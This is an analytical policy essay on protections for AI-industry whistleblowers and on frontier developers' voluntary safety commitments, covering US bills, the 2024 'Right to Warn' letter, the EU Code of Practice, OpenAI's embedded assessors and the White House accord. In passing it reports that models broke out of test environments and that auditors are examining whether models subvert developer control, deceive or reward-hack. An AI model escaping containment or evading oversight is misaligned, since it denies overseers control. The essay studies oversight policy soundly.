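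Other bills overlap with it, including the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would protect employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", with double back pay and reinstatement. The most important feature of Grassley's bill is that it protects reports of dangers that break no law, and the summary mentions no such protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that, unlike the laws in California and Illinois, the draft doesn't require developers to tell staff about their rights or give them an anonymous internal channel.

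The draft would legally require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so staff across the country could report a breach as a violation of federal law. It would also suspend state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, probably including SB 53, for three years. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise leading state protections to a national standard. But a biosecurity tester in California could lose SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risks that involve no violation of law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of the loss of state laws.

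On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft on frontier model oversight as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A month later, Sayidali and colleagues were still discussing the whistleblower clause in the draft rather than one in the new bill, which weakly suggests that the new bill omits the clause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

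The same article describes two more proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If those evaluators were federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act would already prohibit their agency from punishing them for reporting a serious danger, but the companies' own engineers would still need a law like Grassley's.

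The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. They based it on the version their committee approved in June and the one the House passed in July, not on a version amended by the full Senate. A proposal that senators had offered for the Senate floor would therefore be in the bill only if the negotiators added it. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on them under procurement or research. The bill may still include a provision on them, because an employment provision would fit better elsewhere, such as in the division called "Other Matters".

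If the amendment is not included, little time remains to pass the bill. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all its unpassed bills expire, and Grassley would then have to reintroduce his.

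## Public commitments and a right to warn

Grassley's bill would give insiders a legal right to disclose, but most of the openness that frontier developers have agreed to began as a promise. A promise, a duty to publish and a right to disclose can all bring the same fact to light, but the difference between them matters when the company would rather keep quiet. If a test shows that a model helps people make a pathogen, for example, the developer may have promised to publish its results, a statute may require it to, or an engineer may be free to report the result whatever the company wants.

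| | Company's promise | Duty to publish | Individual's right to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's pledge to give outside evaluators access | SB 53's rule that large developers publish a safety framework | California's protection for employees who report lawbreaking |
| Who can demand performance | Usually nobody outside the company | A public authority, such as California's attorney general | The insider, through a court or labour agency |
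| What follows a breach | Bad publicity, and a legal claim only if the promise misled people in a way the law forbids | A fine | Reinstatement, back pay or damages |

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. A legal duty to publish is harder to escape, but it covers only the information that legislators thought to require. A right to disclose can reveal information they did not anticipate, provided that an insider knows about it and is willing to speak.

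### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox described OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, listed a frontier developer as a current employer. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

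The signatories noted that companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. At the time, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not think special corporate structures could overcome these. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns outside the companies.

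The signatories asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
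3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The anonymous process is more ambitious than an ordinary hotline because employees would not have to take the company's word that it couldn't identify them, and their reports could reach experts outside the company.

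### Going public when other channels fail

The fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but they wanted staff to remain free to go public until then. A company could therefore make public disclosures much less likely by creating such a process.

The third principle expressly protects trade secrets, but the fourth asks only that people avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". OpenAI's Joshua Achiam worried that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. How serious the problem is depends on what the employee wants to reveal.

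An engineer who finds that someone has switched off a model's filter against biological weapons could warn the public by disclosing only the model's name, the dates and the fact that the filter is off. These details wouldn't help a competitor much, but they would tell attackers that the model is unprotected, so even this warning could do harm before the company restores the filter.

A secret design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor is a more difficult case. The design may be valuable, and a rival could learn something just from hearing that it works. An employee could still warn, without explaining how the design works, that the company is about to lose its ability to monitor the model. The company would lose some of its lead, which seems acceptable if the danger is serious and both the board and a regulator have ignored it.

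If the employee has found a prompt that makes a model give expert help with a pathogen, publishing the prompt would spread the danger. An evaluator could confirm confidentially that the prompt works, and the public could learn that result. The principle is therefore defensible for disclosing that a danger exists, but not for disclosing instructions that would let somebody cause it. A company that adopts the principle should state this limit explicitly, because frightened people may disagree about which details are necessary.

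It also needs a definition of failure. A board might hear an engineer's concern, take expert advice and decide that the engineer is wrong. If that counts as failure, anyone whose concern is rejected may publish, but if only silence counts, the company can avoid failure by sending a refusal. The independent organisation in the second principle could help, because a refusal would look much worse if outside experts had agreed with the engineer. A time limit would help too, such as the three months that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive allows for feedback.

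### What the companies adopted

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week earlier and that it included many of the company's own board members. No frontier developer has publicly adopted all four principles.

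Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI had already said it would drop them from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic later limited them. But the principle also covers any interference with vested benefits, and OpenAI did not promise that former staff could always take part in share sales.

Companies have done about half of what the signatories asked on anonymous reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all accept anonymous reports, but none of their published policies provides for sending those reports to an independent expert organisation.

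A culture of open criticism is harder to verify. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger could publicly admit that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has led to a dispute over how freely its staff may talk to outsiders.

No developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle, and OpenAI's reporting policy treats media leaks as misconduct. The directive does give some people in Europe a legal right to go public.

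### Kokotajlo and Ball's transparency proposals

Four months after the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo joined Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in proposing that the companies themselves disclose more. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), they argued that the public cannot sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what companies are building. They warned that ill-informed debate might lead to harmful laws, or to inaction when action was needed. They designed each measure to work as law or as a voluntary commitment.

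| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a developer first observes a major new capability | No law requires this. California receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Publish the goals and principles that a developer trains its models to follow | Anthropic and OpenAI already did this in 2024 |
| Publish safety cases, with redactions if necessary | SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, when a company releases a model. OpenAI has argued for requiring safety cases during training |
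| Protect whistleblowers, using SB 1047's final text as a starting point | SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations or catastrophic risks |

Transparency rules gained support quickly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition that included Bengio, Kokotajlo and Ball. Anthropic also supported such rules in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, arguing that public frameworks and system cards would give policymakers evidence on whether stricter rules were needed. Its detailed proposal would have required companies to describe their whistleblower processes, name a responsible officer, and confirm before each release that they had followed their own procedures.

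Legislators have mostly adopted practices that companies already followed. The proposal that companies announce new capabilities as they appear would have changed much more. For example, the public would have learned of a major capability of Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic first observed it, rather than weeks later through a leak, but would not have learned how Anthropic achieved it.

One good objection to this is that rivals may work faster once they know that something is possible. Kokotajlo and Ball suggested that a government institute could announce the capability without naming the developer, but with so few developers, people would soon guess which one it was. Another objection is that the developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major, so a company could avoid announcements by setting its thresholds high. Still, some voluntary practice has moved in this direction.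 In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well successive models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) called this an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

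Signatories of that chapter commit to a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of what would indicate one. A company might tell workers about its whistleblower policy every year and put the policy on its website. It might survey staff anonymously on whether they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Another example is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks (the EU's term for very large-scale harms), if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

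Because these are only examples, a company could argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting every one. An earlier draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment, which would have been much harder to evade.

The EU AI Office checks whether signatories follow the code. Departing from it is not automatically illegal, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine companies that break the act. The code therefore has more force than an ordinary promise, but a dismissed engineer cannot sue under it and would need to rely on the Whistleblowing Directive and the national laws that implement it.

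### OpenAI's promise to embed outside auditors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI, matching a pledge Anthropic had just made. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before assessors publish it, as is normal when disclosing security flaws.

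On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026):

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
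- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than auditing.

Depending on the task, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more access than most outsiders have ever had. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees.

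The rules on conversations matter most for insiders. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so a worried engineer cannot use the assessors as a confidential channel. This is a missed opportunity, because an expert team already working inside OpenAI could have been the independent recipient that the 2024 signatories wanted.

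Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

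No outside body checks whether OpenAI keeps Altman's promise. The assessors provide a partial check, because they can tell the public what access they lacked. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights to disclose this "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. These rights don't remove the burden on evaluators, though. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run a long process to inform the public about risks at AI companies, complains that evaluators like METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

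The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned in October that the company might use their firing to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope", Forlini reported. After the announcement, Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

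The pilot is valuable, and OpenAI could expand it. But ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, so the assessors do not yet have employee-like access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

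1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

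The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

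The deadline for hiring an auditor is easy to meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for an audit that starts in the summer. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, so a pilot lasting a few weeks or months might count.

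Each company largely checks itself, through a team it employs, an auditor it hires and a committee of its own directors. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October. The task force can ask about progress in meetings, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no penalty for failure.

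None of the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published or protects an employee who tells the auditor that a control has failed. An auditor who talks only to people chosen by management could easily miss such a failure. A short clause giving every employee confidential access to the auditor would take little effort and make the audits much more useful.

### Whether promises are enough

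Supporters of voluntary commitments argue, with some justification, that law moves too slowly for AI. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles from an earlier House report on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In California, about fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and SB 53 coming into force. By contrast, OpenAI signed up its assessors 65 days after Altman's promise. Developers took about two months to negotiate the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI that LaCasse reported in December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

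Companies can also try things that a legislature would not know how to specify. For example, nobody had settled how an embedded assessor should work, and OpenAI, Apollo and the others are now finding out. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves governance questions unanswered.

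Some voluntary conduct has been sincere and has required sacrifice. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale although its framework did not require this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government test their models.

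Companies have a worse record of keeping promises that limit how they use their resources or compete. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

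The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023 had the same accountability gap as the new accord. They included outside testing for dangerous capabilities, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). But O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord does specify who will do the audits, but it lets the companies choose the auditor.

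A simple calculation shows when a company that cares only about money would keep a promise. Let *C* be the cost of keeping it, *p* the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and *L* the company's loss if they do. The company keeps the promise when:

*C* < *p* × *L*

Suppose that delaying a model for a promised test costs $50 million, and that skipping the test would cost $100 million in lost trust if discovered. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss from skipping is $20 million, so the company skips the test. If employees can report safely and the chance rises to 60%, the expected loss is $60 million and the company runs the test. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would change very little. A European fine of $600 million would change the decision even at a 20% chance of discovery.

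The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out that real executives also care about safety and their reputations. But it explains why companies tend to keep promises that demand little of them, and why voluntary commitments depend so much on insiders. It also means the list of known broken promises is probably incomplete, since outsiders can't count a breach nobody reported.

AIWI founder Karl Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the OpenAI dismissals expose the danger of self-policing. The reasons for those dismissals are still disputed, so they don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for speaking about safety. Koch's argument is strong even without that proof, because a company that polices itself also decides what its staff may tell the auditor. OpenAI's approved lists show how tightly it can control those conversations.

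Voluntary commitments are therefore useful for discovering what works but are a poor way to make a company do something expensive. SB 53 offers a compromise by requiring large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. If the companies it covers wrote the accord's terms into those frameworks, California's attorney general could enforce the terms, and employees in the state could report a breach as a violation of law. The signatories have already accepted in the accord that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.
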